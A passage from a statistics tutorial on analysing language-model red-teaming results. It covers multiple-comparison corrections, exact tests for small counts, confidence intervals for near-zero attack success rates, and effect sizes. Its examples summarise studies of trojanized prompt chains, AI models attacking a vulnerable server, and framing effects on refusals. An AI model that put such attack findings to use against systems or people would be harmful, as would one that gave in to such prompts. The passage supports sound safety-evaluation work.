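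Holm's correction controls the same error rate as Bonferroni and loses less power. It multiplies the smallest p-value by six, the next by five, then four, and so on. Any corrected value smaller than the one before it is raised to match. The multiplier can shrink because a false positive requires a true null hypothesis. If the first rejection was correct, at most five true null hypotheses remain, and if it was wrong, the false positive has already happened. Holm never gives a larger corrected value than Bonferroni, so the main advantage of Bonferroni is that it is easier to do by hand.

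The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the differences declared significant. An evaluator who uses it at 5% accepts that up to about one in twenty of those findings will be wrong on average. The procedure multiplies the smallest p-value by 6/1, the second by 6/2, the third by 6/3 and so on, then lowers any value that exceeds the one after it. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. Comparisons between pairs of models don't fit those conditions neatly, so the guarantee is less secure here than Holm's.

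All three corrections give A against D an adjusted p-value of 0.066, so no pair is significant at 0.05. The data still suggest that A complies more often than D, and the uncorrected result remains the best evidence on that one question. But the evaluator can't pick this pair out of six and report 0.011 as if it were the only test.

Some analysts run the pair tests only if the overall test is significant, and don't correct them for multiple comparisons. With four models, this doesn't fully protect against false positives. Suppose model A is much worse than B, C and D, which are equal. The overall test will usually be significant because of A, and the three tests among B, C and D then have about a 12% chance of producing at least one false positive. Holm's method doesn't need an overall test first.

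### Which tests form one family

Now suppose A is the model in use, B, C and D are possible replacements, and the evaluator planned from the start to compare each candidate only with A. The family then has three tests, and Holm's corrected p-values are 0.033 for D, 0.085 for B and 0.190 for C. The difference between A and D is now significant, although the success counts are still 18 and 7.

The evaluator's intentions can change the result because they determine how many chances there were to find a difference. The evaluator therefore has to fix the family of comparisons before anyone sees the counts. If an evaluator tests all six pairs and then decides that only three mattered, correcting for three makes the adjusted p-values smaller without strengthening the evidence.

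Real evaluations can produce far more tests. Four models form six pairs, so comparing every pair in ten harm categories under three attacks takes 6 × 10 × 3 = 180 tests. If there were no true differences, about nine of these tests would be significant at the 0.05 level on average.

These 180 tests need not all form one family. A workable rule is to group tests that could each support the same claim. If the report will state that "model A is less safe than model B in at least one harm category", a significant result in any category would support it, so the ten categories belong together. The same applies to attacks if the claim is that some attack works better on A than on B. If a separate team handles each harm category and acts only on its own result, each category can be its own family. If the goal is to pick categories for closer study, it is usually better to control the false discovery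 rate, since a few false leads matter little.

It also helps to choose one main comparison in advance, such as the new model's overall attack success rate against the old model's. That test needs no correction for the exploratory tests, as long as its result is reported whatever it is.

### Whether to correct at all

The case for correcting for multiple comparisons is strongest when someone will select from the results. A developer that compares its model with three rivals in ten categories makes 30 comparisons. If it advertises only the best result, the uncorrected p-value makes that result look more surprising than it is, because that p-value is valid only for a single comparison chosen in advance.

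Bonferroni's correction makes real differences harder to detect. If the true rates of A and D were 36% and 14%, an uncorrected test with 50 prompts per model would detect the difference about 73% of the time. With the correction for six tests, it would do so about 46% of the time.

In safety work, correcting for multiple comparisons can do more harm than good, because it makes false alarms rarer but missed problems more likely. For example, a developer might check whether an update has made a model worse in any of ten harm categories. A false alarm means running some more prompts, whereas a missed problem may reach users. It would be better to treat every uncorrected p-value below 0.05 as a reason to look again, then test those categories on fresh prompts.

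Another argument against correction is that the choice of which tests form a family is partly arbitrary. An evaluator who tests 20 harm categories faces a stricter standard in each than one who tests five, and so is penalized for being thorough. This argument has some merit, but it supports publishing all the comparisons more than ignoring how many there were. With the counts and uncorrected p-values for every test, readers can apply the correction that suits their own question. Claims that single out particular models or categories should still be reported with the corrected p-value.

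### One model, two prompt sets

The rows of the table can also be two prompt sets given to one model. The null hypothesis is then that the model complies equally often with both sets, and the arithmetic is the same.

In *Mitigating Trojanized Prompt Chains in Educational LLM Use Cases*, Charles, Curry and Charles (2025) ran 500 trials of school-themed conversations on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, and recorded how often the model gave an unsafe answer. The conversations came in two sets, abbreviated PCELD and SCC. The researchers compared the four combinations of model and set in one test and reported a chi-squared of 0.450 with three degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.930.

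The researchers publish trial numbers and success percentages, which give counts of 23 successes in 128 trials and 25 in 130 for GPT-3.5, and 24 in 119 and 21 in 123 for GPT-4. These counts reproduce the chi-squared statistic of 0.450. Entering the percentages as counts would have given 0.37, so the researchers tested the raw counts.

For GPT-4 alone, the counts by the risk level of the conversation are as follows.

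| Risk level | PCELD | SCC |
|---|---|---|
| High | 22 of 35 (63%) | 15 of 43 (35%) |
| Medium | 2 of 34 (6%) | 6 of 34 (18%) |
| Low | 0 of 50 | 0 of 46 |
| All | 24 of 119 (20%) | 21 of 123 (17%) |

The bottom row gives a chi-squared of 0.38 and a p-value of 0.54. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from PCELD succeeding 7 percentage points less often to 13 points more often. The 96 low-risk trials, none of which succeeded, also lower both rates.

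In the high-risk row, by contrast, a 28-point gap gives a chi-squared of 6.06 and a p-value of 0.014. The difference goes the other way in the medium-risk row, which is why the totals are so close, but the expected counts there are only 4 successes in each set.

The high-risk GPT-4 result would be weak support for a claim that one set is more effective. The same comparison is possible at high and medium risk for each of the two models, which makes four tests, and a Bonferroni or Holm correction raises the p-value from 0.014 to 0.055. Nobody singled out the high-risk GPT-4 comparison in advance, either. The result is still a good reason to run new high-risk conversations.

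Even the uncorrected p-value may be too small. Charles and colleagues do not state how many different conversations they used in the 500 trials. If they ran a few scripts many times each, the trials within a script would tend to succeed or fail together, and the table would contain less evidence than 500 independent trials would.

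## Small counts and rates near zero

Pearson's test uses a smooth curve to approximate the distribution of whole-number counts. This causes little error for models A and B, which have 27 successes between them. But when a well-defended model complies with none of its 50 harmful prompts, or only two, both the curve and the usual confidence interval formula can give misleading results.

### Where the rule of five comes from

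Suppose two models, each tested on 50 prompts, comply with five in total. If their true rates are equal, we expect 2.5 successes per model, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. A normal curve with that mean and standard deviation puts about 5% of its area below zero, although a count can't be negative. The curve is also symmetrical, while the real distribution has a longer upper tail.

The usual safeguard is to require every expected count to be at least 5. *Yates and Contingency Tables* (Hitchcock, 2009) reports that Yates quoted this as an existing rule of thumb in a 1934 paper. Textbooks more often credit Cochran, who discussed the minimum in *The χ2 Test of Goodness of Fit* (1952) and published a more detailed rule in 1954.

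Cochran also stated how much error he would accept, which most textbooks leave out. According to *The Tale of Cochran's Rule* (Kroonenberg and Verbeek, 2018), he considered the chi-squared approximation good enough if the exact p-value was between 0.04 and 0.06 when the approximation gave 0.05. For tables larger than two by two, he allowed expected counts as low as 1 if no more than about one cell in five had an expected count below 5. For two-by-two tables, he recommended Fisher's exact test if the total count was below 20, or if it was between 20 and 40 and any expected count was below 5 (quoted in MedCalc's *Chi-squared test*).

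The one-in-five allowance is not much use for attack success rates. If every model gets the same number of prompts, they all have the same expected number of successes. When that number is below 5, half the cells in the table are below 5, which is more than the allowance permits. Four models therefore need at least 20 successes in total to meet the rule, and models A to D met it with 46.

Kroonenberg and Verbeek show how the chi-squared approximation can go wrong, using a table of 12 patients and three treatment options in which every expected count is below 5. The approximation gives a p-value of 0.0498, but the exact calculation gives 0.12.

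The rule of five is stricter than necessary for many two-by-two tables. Campbell (2007), in *Chi-Squared and Fisher-Irwin Tests of Two-by-Two Tables with Small Sample Recommendations*, compared the false positive rates of several versions of these tests. He recommended a slightly modified chi-squared test, the N−1 test, when every expected count is at least 1, and Fisher's exact test otherwise.

If two models both have a true success rate of 5% and face 50 prompts each, direct calculation shows that Pearson's test gives a false positive at the 0.05 level about 4% of the time. This is below the nominal 5%, even though the expected number of successes is only 2.5 per model.

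### A against B under four tests

Egon Pearson's N−1 test multiplies Karl Pearson's chi-squared statistic by (N − 1)/N, where N is the total number of prompts, because the variance calculated from the observed rate is slightly too small on average. For A against B, the statistic falls from 4.11 to 4.07 and the p-value rises from 0.043 to 0.044. The correction matters only when N is much smaller.

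Yates's continuity correction makes a bigger difference. Yates illustrated the problem with a simple case that Hitchcock retells. The probability of four or fewer successes in ten fair coin tosses is 0.377. A normal curve cut off at 4 gives 0.264, because it leaves out half of the bar that stands for four successes. Cutting it off at 4.5 gives 0.376. In a contingency table, the same idea means moving every observed count half a unit towards its expected count:

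corrected chi-squared = sum of (|observed − expected| − 0.5)² / expected

Every cell for A and B differs from its expected count by 4.5, which the correction reduces to 4. This lowers the statistic to 3.25 and raises the p-value to 0.072.

Yates wanted his correction to match the test that Fisher had recently devised, which uses no curve at all. Fisher's exact test takes the row and column totals as given. A and B had 27 successes between them on 100 prompts. If the two models are equally safe, those 27 successes could have fallen on any of the 100 prompts with equal probability, and it is a matter of chance how many of the 27 belong to A. The probability that A has exactly k of them is

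P(k) = C(50, k) × C(50, 27 − k) / C(100, 27)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For k = 18 this gives 0.0236. Adding the probabilities for 19, 20 and so on up to 27 gives 0.0352 for a result at least this unfavourable to A. A result equally unfavourable to B has the same probability, because both models had 50 prompts, so the two-sided p-value is 0.070. (If the models have different numbers of prompts, the two tails differ, and software usually adds up all tables that are no more probable than the observed one.)

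The table below compares these tests on A against B and on two sets of smaller counts, all with 50 prompts per model. The last row is the mid-p version of Fisher's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed table and of its mirror image.

| Test | 18 against 9 | 0 against 5 | 0 against 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.043 | 0.022 | 0.012 |
| N−1 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 0.012 |
| Yates | 0.072 | 0.066 | 0.035 |
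| Fisher | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.027 |
| Fisher, mid-p | 0.047 | 0.028 | 0.013 |

So the difference between A and B is significant under three of these tests but not the other two. The tests can disagree more in smaller samples. *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* (Choi, Blume and Dupont, 2015) compares one success in ten with five in ten and reports p-values from 0.049 to 0.143, depending on the test.

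When different tests give different p-values for the same data, researchers can pick the answer they like. Salas, García-Magariños and colleagues (2014), in *The saga of the many studies*, reanalysed a cancer study in which 69 of 104 patients and 60 of 114 controls belonged to a certain genetic lineage. The original researchers reported an uncorrected chi-squared p-value of 0.0396. Fisher's test gives 0.0532 and Yates's correction gives 0.0549. Salas and colleagues argue that the samples were too small for the chi-squared test, but this criticism is weak because the smallest expected count was above 40. They make a better point when they argue that nobody should choose a test because it reaches significance.

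### Why Fisher's test is cautious

Once we fix the total number of successes, only a few results are possible. With 27 successes, a split of 17 to 10 has a Fisher p-value of 0.176, a split of 18 to 9 has 0.070 and a split of 19 to 8 has 0.023. A cut-off of 0.05 therefore requires a split of at least 19 to 8, which happens only 2.3% of the time if the models are equally safe. Statisticians call such a test conservative because its real false positive rate is below the stated one.

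The problem gets worse as successes become rarer. With five successes in total, even the most lopsided result, 0 against 5, has a p-value of 0.056, so no result can be significant at the 0.05 level, however different the models are. A result of 0 against 6 does get below 0.05. If both models have a true rate of 5%, Fisher's test gives a false positive less than 1% of the time, compared with about 4% for Pearson's.

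When a test's actual false positive rate is below the chosen level, the test has less power. An evaluator who accepts a 5% risk of false positives but gets less than 1% will miss more real differences than they intended.

Bland (2013), in *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?*, simulated 10,000 comparisons between two groups of ten with no true difference. Both Fisher's test and the chi-squared test produced only a handful of distinct p-values. Even with 1,000 observations per group, the distribution had pronounced peaks and gaps, although 5.6% of the p-values were below 0.05, close to the intended 5%.

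### Barnard's and Boschloo's tests

Fisher's calculation considers only repetitions of the evaluation in which the two models again have 27 successes between them. Barnard's test also includes repetitions with 24 or 31. It treats each model's count as a separate binomial variable (the number of successes in a fixed number of independent tries) and proceeds as follows:

1. Rank all possible pairs of counts by how strongly they suggest a difference. Software commonly uses the z-statistic for this, though Barnard's original ranking was more complicated.
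2. Assume some common success rate for both models and add up the probabilities of every pair that ranks at least as high as the observed one.
3. Repeat this for every common rate from 0% to 100% and take the largest sum as the p-value.

The third step is necessary because nobody knows the common rate. Taking the worst case guarantees that the false positive rate stays at or below the stated level whatever the common rate is.

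For A against B, this method gives a p-value just under 0.05. For 0 against 5, it gives a p-value between 0.02 and 0.03, about half of Fisher's 0.056. Fisher's test considers only repetitions with exactly five successes in total, and among those a split of 0 to 5 is fairly probable. This method also includes repetitions with other totals, and for most totals a result this extreme is rarer.

Boschloo's test differs only in its ranking, which orders the pairs of counts by their Fisher p-values. It then calculates how often a Fisher p-value this low would occur, again using the common success rate that makes this probability largest. The result is never larger than Fisher's p-value, so Boschloo's test detects every difference that Fisher's detects and usually some others. If the true rates are 3% and 20%, Fisher's test needs 60 prompts per model to detect the difference 80% of the time, while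 Boschloo's needs 52.

### The dispute over fixed totals

Statisticians have argued since the 1940s about whether Fisher's test should be replaced, and its supporters have a serious argument even against Boschloo's test. When A and B have 27 successes between them, the total gives almost no information about how the successes divide. Many statisticians hold that a test should treat such an uninformative feature of the data as fixed. On this view, evaluations with 24 or 31 successes are irrelevant to interpreting the actual counts, because they didn't happen. These statisticians also object to the lower p-value that Barnard's test gives for 0 against 5, because it comes partly from repetitions with totals that could hardly have produced so extreme a result.

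Yates defended the fixed totals on similar grounds, and Hitchcock describes two more of Yates's arguments. One is that a test gives the same answer if we swap the rows and columns, so if the evaluator can treat the row totals as fixed, the column totals should be treated the same way. The other is that we can imagine a single group of observations whose labels are assigned at random. Hitchcock doubts that this matches how people usually collect such data.

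Opponents reply that the evaluator chose the number of prompts but not the number of successful attacks. According to Choi and colleagues' summary of the debate, some opponents accept Fisher's test only when the study design fixes both sets of totals. Barnard argued that two populations with their own success rates call for two binomial variables. Opponents also point out that the total number of successes carries a little information about whether the rates differ, and that treating the total as fixed discards it.

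Choi and colleagues calculated how much information is lost by fixing the total and found that it is often almost none. They attribute the problems with Fisher's test to the small number of possible results, which p-values make worse. The effect is smaller for a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the observed counts, and for the mid-p version of Fisher's test. The best reading of the dispute seems to be that one can accept the argument for fixing the total and still consider Fisher's p-value a poor guide when only six or seven splits are possible.

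For a test that evaluators will use repeatedly at a stated false positive rate, the practical evidence favours the alternatives to Fisher's exact test. Lydersen, Fagerland and Laake, in *Recommended tests for association in 2×2 tables*, report that tests such as Barnard's and Boschloo's keep to the significance level and generally have more power than Fisher's in small and moderate samples. These tests used to take too long to compute, but that is no longer a problem. Hasselblad and Lokhnygina (2007), in *Tests for 2 x 2 Tables in Clinical Trials*, reach a similar conclusion, but find that the mid-p version of Fisher's test and Barnard's test both keep to the significance level and have more power only at certain sample sizes. They also find Yates's correction always inferior to Fisher's test. The correction was a useful shortcut for hand calculation, but there is little reason to use it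 now.

### Choosing a test before seeing the counts

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by naming one test in the evaluation plan and using it whatever the counts are. Boschloo's test is a good default for comparing two models with separate random samples of prompts. It doesn't require a minimum expected count, and it keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen significance level. SciPy, a standard Python library, includes it.

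Pearson's test or the N−1 version is also reasonable if the plan specifies it and the evaluator expects at least five successes per model. If the plan allows a switch to another test for small counts, it should state the threshold and name both tests. Expected counts depend only on the totals, so under such a rule the choice of test doesn't depend on which model came out ahead. For three or more models with few successes, an exact version of the chi-squared test works like Fisher's. It lists every table with the same totals and adds up the probabilities of the tables whose chi-squared statistic is at least as large as the observed one.

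The evaluator would report the p-value from whichever test the plan for A and B had named, either 0.043 from Pearson's or 0.070 from Fisher's. Neither p-value deserves much more confidence than the other. If there was no plan, the evaluator should report both.

### Confidence intervals near 0%

The usual formula for a confidence interval around a single rate, the Wald interval, is

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n)

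With no successes on 50 prompts, the expression under the root is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. This would mean that 50 refusals prove the model never complies. With one success, the interval runs from −2% to 6%, and the error is easier to see because a rate can't be negative.

If a safe model's true attack success rate is 2%, an evaluation with 50 prompts has a 36% chance of finding no successes. When that happens, the Wald interval misses the true rate, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate less than 64% of the time.

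The fault lies in using the observed rate to calculate the standard error. The Wilson interval instead asks, for each possible true rate, how much the observed rate would typically vary if that were the truth. It includes every true rate that is within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate. Solving for the two end points gives

(rate + z²/2n ± z × √(rate × (1 − rate)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

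with z = 1.96. For model A, z²/n is 3.84/50, or 0.077. The centre of the interval is (0.36 + 0.038)/1.077 = 0.370 and its half-width is 0.129, so the interval runs from 24% to 50%. For B it runs from 10% to 31%. Both centres lie somewhat closer to 50% than the observed rates do, and this shift keeps the interval from collapsing at 0%. The Wilson interval isn't perfect either. At a true rate of 2% and 50 prompts, it contains the truth about 92% of the time.

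The overlap between the intervals for A and B, from 24% to 31%, does not show that the difference is due to chance. For that we need an interval for the difference itself. Newcombe's method builds one from the two Wilson intervals. The lower limit combines the distance from A's rate down to its lower limit with the distance from B's rate up to its upper limit:

lower limit = 0.18 − √((0.360 − 0.241)² + (0.308 − 0.180)²) = 0.006

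The upper limit uses the other two distances and is 0.34, so the true gap could plausibly be anything from 0.6 to 34 percentage points. The earlier Wald interval of 1 to 35 points is nearly the same because neither rate is close to zero.

Newcombe's interval excludes zero even though Fisher's p-value is 0.070. The same happens for 0 against 5, where the interval runs from about 1 to 21 points and Fisher's p-value is 0.056. The earlier rule that a 95% interval contains exactly the gaps with p-values above 0.05 holds only if both come from the same method. Anyone who reports Fisher's test with Newcombe's interval should note that the two can disagree.

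### What zero successes can show

When a model refuses everything, the most useful number is an upper bound on its true attack success rate. If that rate is p, the probability that 50 attacks all fail is (1 − p)^50, which equals 0.05 when p is 5.8%. At any higher rate, 50 failures would have less than a 5% chance, so 0 successes out of 50 are still compatible with a true rate of about 6%.

The bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of prompts, which gives 6% for 50 prompts and 1% for 300. This bound is one-sided, and the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is a little higher. For 50 prompts, it is 7.1% by both Wilson's formula and the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities and guarantees at least 95% coverage.

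Even a 5.8% success rate per answer may be far from safe, since an attacker with ten independent tries would succeed at least once 45% of the time.

### How often the usual intervals fail

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) report the most thorough test of these methods for language models in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the normal approximation behind the Wald interval. They argue that evaluators should stop using such intervals when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred data points.

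They tested this on simulated evaluations, where the true success rate is known. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. For each of these 80,000 simulated evaluations, they calculated intervals by several methods, at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. Repeating the simulations with different random seeds barely changed the results.

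With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results with replacement to see how much the rate varies, also fell short. If a model refuses all 50 attacks, every resample also contains 50 failures, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty about the rate. The Wilson interval performed well, and Bowyer and colleagues prefer it to the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is wider than necessary.

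The Wald interval's 92.5% coverage at 100 questions is an average over all true rates, and coverage is lowest near 0% and 100%. It is close to the nominal level for a model like A, with a rate of 36%, but well below 92.5% for a model with a rate of 2%.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated three more complicated situations:

- **Two models with separate questions.** Normal-theory intervals for the difference again fell far short in small samples. Intervals derived from Fisher's test, for the ratio of the two models' odds of success, erred in the other direction and were too wide.
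- **Questions in groups,** such as several about one text. The standard adjustment, clustered standard errors, did not restore the intended coverage when samples were small.
- **Two models with the same questions.** Here they made the models' results mostly rise and fall together, as question difficulty would. Normal-theory intervals for the paired differences, and the bootstrap, still covered too little in small samples.

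In all of these, Bayesian intervals came closest to the intended coverage. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that states how plausible each true rate is before the data arrive, and updates it with the results. Bowyer and colleagues use a flat prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. The updated distribution, the posterior, then has a simple form:

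posterior = Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures)

The Beta distribution is a standard family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Model A's posterior is Beta(19, 33) and B's is Beta(10, 42). If we draw a few thousand random pairs, with one value from each posterior, A's value is larger in about 98% of them. The middle 95% of the differences gives an interval very close to Newcombe's.

Many people wrongly read a p-value as giving this probability that A complies more often than B. The probability adds no evidence, though. Half of Pearson's p-value is 0.021, and one minus that is also about 98%. It also depends on the flat prior, which assumes that the two models' rates are unrelated and gives no weight to the possibility that they are exactly equal. If B is a lightly modified copy of A, both assumptions are doubtful, and 98% is probably too high.

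The main simulations also favoured the Bayesian method, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same flat distribution that the analysis used as its prior. Under that condition, a 95% Bayesian interval contains the true value 95% of the time on average by construction. In an appendix they drew the rates from other distributions, including one centred near 17%, about B's rate. The Bayesian intervals for a single model were then wider than necessary in small samples, but the excess shrank quickly with more data. Coverage generally didn't fall below that of the normal-theory intervals. The method therefore still works when the prior doesn't match the true rates, but for some kinds of model its coverage is less close to 95% than in the main results.

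Bowyer and colleagues agree that normal theory works well enough when its assumptions hold. They still favor the alternatives because nobody can easily tell in advance whether a sample is large enough, and the alternatives are about as easy to use and no worse in large samples. They deliberately avoid naming a sample size at which normal theory becomes safe.

How much the choice of confidence interval matters for an attack success rate depends more on the number of successes than on the number of prompts. With 18 successes in one group and 9 in the other, the choice moves the limits by one percentage point or less. With no successes on 500 prompts, the Wald interval has zero width, even though the true rate could be as high as 0.6%.

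## Effect sizes: what they add to a p-value

Even a large difference between two models may not reach significance when there are few successes, while a small difference can be significant when there are many prompts. Suppose two models each face 10,000 prompts and comply with 5% and 6% of them. The chi-squared statistic is 9.6 and the p-value is about 0.002, much smaller than the 0.043 for A against B. But the gap is one percentage point, compared with 18 for A and B.

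For a table with two outcomes, success and failure, a simple formula separates the size of the difference from the number of prompts:

chi-squared = N × V²

N is the total number of prompts, and V is Cramér's V, which measures the size of the difference. V is 0.02 for the two models with 10,000 prompts each and 0.20 for A and B. The larger evaluation has 200 times as many prompts, so its chi-squared statistic is larger even though its V is only about a tenth as large.

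A difference with a small effect size can still be important. If each of those two models received a million harmful requests, the second would comply with 10,000 more of them than the first. Whether that matters depends on harm and scale, which neither the p-value nor V measures.

### Cramér's V and phi

The general definition, for a table with r rows and c columns, is

V = √(chi-squared / (N × min(r − 1, c − 1)))

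*Phi, Fei, Fo, Fum* (Ben-Shachar, Patil and colleagues, 2023) explains that the denominator is the largest value chi-squared can reach in a table of that size, so V is the square root of the fraction of that maximum that the data reach. In a table of successes and failures, c − 1 is 1, so the denominator is N however many models there are. V is 0 if all the models have the same success rate, and 1 if some models always comply and the rest never do.

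For two models, V is the same as the absolute value of phi, the ordinary correlation coefficient between two columns of zeros and ones. One column records which model received the prompt and the other records whether the attack succeeded. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a comparison of statistics for two-by-two tables, gives a formula that skips the expected counts. If the cells are a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, then

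V = |ad − bc| / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

For A and B, this is |18 × 41 − 32 × 9| / √(50 × 50 × 27 × 73) = 450/2,220 = 0.20. For all four models, V is √(7.79/200), which is also 0.20.

Anyone can calculate V from a published chi-squared statistic, the sample size and the dimensions of the table. Charles and colleagues reported a chi-squared of 0.450 for their 500 trials of school-themed conversations, which gives a V of 0.03. It helps to check whether the software corrected the statistic, because SciPy's chi-squared function applies Yates's correction to two-by-two tables by default, which lowers V for A and B to 0.18.

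### Differences, ratios and odds

V is one of several effect sizes, and it is rarely the most informative when there are only two models. The table gives four alternatives for comparing A with B.

| Measure | Calculation | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 0.36 − 0.18 | 18 points | 1 to 34 points |
| Risk ratio | 0.36 / 0.18 | 2.0 | 1.0 to 4.0 |
| Odds ratio | (18/32) / (9/41) | 2.56 | 1.02 to 6.46 |
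| Cohen's h | 2 arcsin √0.36 − 2 arcsin √0.18 | 0.41 | 0.02 to 0.80 |

The risk difference is the number to use for estimating harm. If each model received 100 more requests like these, we would expect A to comply with about 18 more than B. The interval in the table is Newcombe's.

The risk ratio is how many times as often A complies as B. It suits claims such as "the new safeguard halves the success rate", and it remains informative when both rates are low. However, it changes if we count refusals instead of successes. A complies 2.0 times as often as B, but B refuses only 1.28 times as often as A (82% against 64%). Both statements are correct, so a developer could report whichever sounds better.

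The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, 18/32 for A and 9/41 for B. Dividing A's odds by B's gives an odds ratio of 2.56. Counting refusals instead of successes only inverts it, to 1/2.56, which isn't true of the risk ratio. Logistic regression, the standard regression method for yes-or-no outcomes, also produces odds ratios when an evaluator adjusts for harm category or type of attack. But odds are unintuitive, and readers tend to take an odds ratio of 2.56 to mean that A complies 2.56 times as often as B. That reading is nearly right when both rates are low, as with rates of 5% and 1%, where the odds ratio is 5.2 and the risk ratio 5.0. It is badly wrong for rates of 98% and 90%, where the odds ratio is 5.4 and the risk ratio only 1.09.

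Ratios can't fall below zero but have no upper limit, so their intervals are usually calculated on a logarithmic scale. For the odds ratio, the standard error of the logarithm is

√(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

With the counts for A and B, the standard error of the log odds ratio is 0.47. Adding and subtracting 1.96 × 0.47 from log 2.56 and exponentiating the results gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 6.46 for the odds ratio. For the risk ratio, the standard error on the log scale is √(1/18 − 1/50 + 1/9 − 1/50), or 0.36, and the interval is from just under 1 to 4.0.

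*The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), a study of refusals by conversational models, uses the same formula for odds ratios but a cruder method for risk ratios. It divides the lower Wilson limit for one model by the upper limit for the other to get the lower end of the interval, and divides the first model's upper limit by the other's lower limit to get the upper end. For A and B, that gives 0.8 to 5.1. This interval is wider than necessary because the method assumes that the two true rates lie at opposite ends of their Wilson intervals.

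### Odds ratios with a zero cell

If one model never complies, the odds ratio is either zero or infinite, and the standard error includes a division by zero. The usual repair, the Haldane-Anscombe correction, adds 0.5 to every cell. For 5 successes against 0, with 50 prompts each, it gives

(5.5/45.5) / (0.5/50.5) = 12.2

with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 227. The 12.2 owes a lot to the choice of 0.5. Adding 0.1 to each cell instead would give an odds ratio of 57. An exact interval based on the same probabilities as Fisher's test runs from 0.95 to infinity, which is a fair description of how little these counts reveal about the ratio.

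The risk difference, 10 points here, can be calculated without adding half-successes to the cells. If both models comply 0 out of 50 times, the difference is zero, with an interval from −7 to +7 points, whereas V and the risk ratio are undefined. Evaluators with a zero cell should therefore report the counts and the risk difference. If they also need an odds ratio, they should state what they added to the cells.

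### Cohen's h

Rates near 0% or 100% vary less from sample to sample than rates near 50%. Cohen's h compensates by stretching the ends of the scale with an arcsine function. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a study of whether language models can control their own internal representations, uses h to compare proportions and gives its standard error:

√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

This formula depends only on the sample sizes, so with 50 prompts per model the standard error is 0.2 whatever the rates are. Dividing 0.41 by 0.2 gives 2.05, almost the same as the z-statistic of 2.03.

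Two differences with the same h are therefore about equally easy to detect with the same number of prompts. This makes h useful for planning an evaluation, but it is much less useful for describing the result. For example, in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four models attack a deliberately vulnerable server 100 times each and recorded which of its services they broke into. GPT-4o-mini succeeded with one kind of database attack in 69% of runs and a small Qwen model in 44%. On another service, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 98% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 85%. Both comparisons have an h of 0.51, although the first gap is 25 points and the second is 13.

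An effect size is also only as reliable as the rates used to calculate it. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 61% of runs on that second service and GPT-4o-mini in 98%, which gives an h of 1.07. But overload errors at the provider cut short 39 of Claude's 100 runs, and Erdem had accidentally run Claude at a higher temperature than the other models. A large part of that h may therefore come from the overload errors rather than from a difference between the models.

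Correcting for multiple comparisons changes the p-values but not the effect sizes. Erdem followed this standard practice when he corrected for 37 tests. The largest of many effect sizes probably overstates the true difference, because chance helped make it the largest.

### What V leaves out

V has no direction, so it would still be 0.20 if B had 18 successes and A had 9. With more than two models, V doesn't show which of them differ. V for models A to D would still be 0.20 if D were the worst model and A the best.

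It also depends on how common success is. For two models with the same number of prompts,

V = risk difference / (2 × √(m × (1 − m)))

where m is the average of the two rates. Take one model that complies with 1% of 1,000 prompts and another that complies with 5% of 1,000. The p-value is below one in a million and the second model complies five times as often, but V is only 0.12. Rates of 44% and 56% give the same V. The first pair might be the more worrying one, if the 1% model is the old version and the 5% model is its replacement.

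When attacks rarely succeed, V can't get very high. If attacks never succeed on one model and succeed 5% of the time on another, V is 0.16. The second model's rate would have to reach 40% for V to reach 0.5.

V also depends on how the prompts are split between A and B, though not on their total number. If A had 50 prompts and B had 500, with rates of 36% and 18% as before, V would fall from 0.20 to 0.13 and the p-value would fall from 0.043 to 0.002.

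Researchers often describe effect sizes with labels that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in a handbook for the behavioural sciences. For a chi-squared table, the labels apply to w, which equals V × √min(r − 1, c − 1). A w of 0.10 is small, 0.30 is medium and 0.50 is large. *Investigation of timing of surgery and other factors possibly influencing outcome*, which covers 1,501 dogs with slipped discs, uses the same three values. Cohen did not base them on evidence about spinal disease in dogs or about harmful prompts.

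The labels small, medium and large are defined for w, so the cut-offs for V change with the size of the table. *StereoTales* (2026), which looks for stereotypes in stories written by language models, therefore sets its threshold for a medium association at 0.3 divided by √min(r − 1, c − 1). When the only outcomes are success and failure, the square root is 1 and the cut-offs stay at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. If the judge uses three categories, such as Larsen's refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, and there are at least three models, the cut-offs drop to 0.07, 0.21 and 0.35.

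Cohen's h has its own cut-offs for small, medium and large effects (0.20, 0.50 and 0.80), which *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) applies to how often models cooperate in games. These labels can differ from those for V. With 0 successes in 50 prompts against 5 in 50, h is 0.64 (medium) but V is 0.23 (small).

The "large" label also covers a wide range, because h can go up to 3.14. *DeflectBench* (2026) measures how the framing of a request changes models' refusals. For a political framing compared with a direct request, h was 1.03 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 1.92 for GPT-5.5, both "large". Starting from 0%, a rate would have to rise to 24% to produce the first value and to 67% to produce the second.

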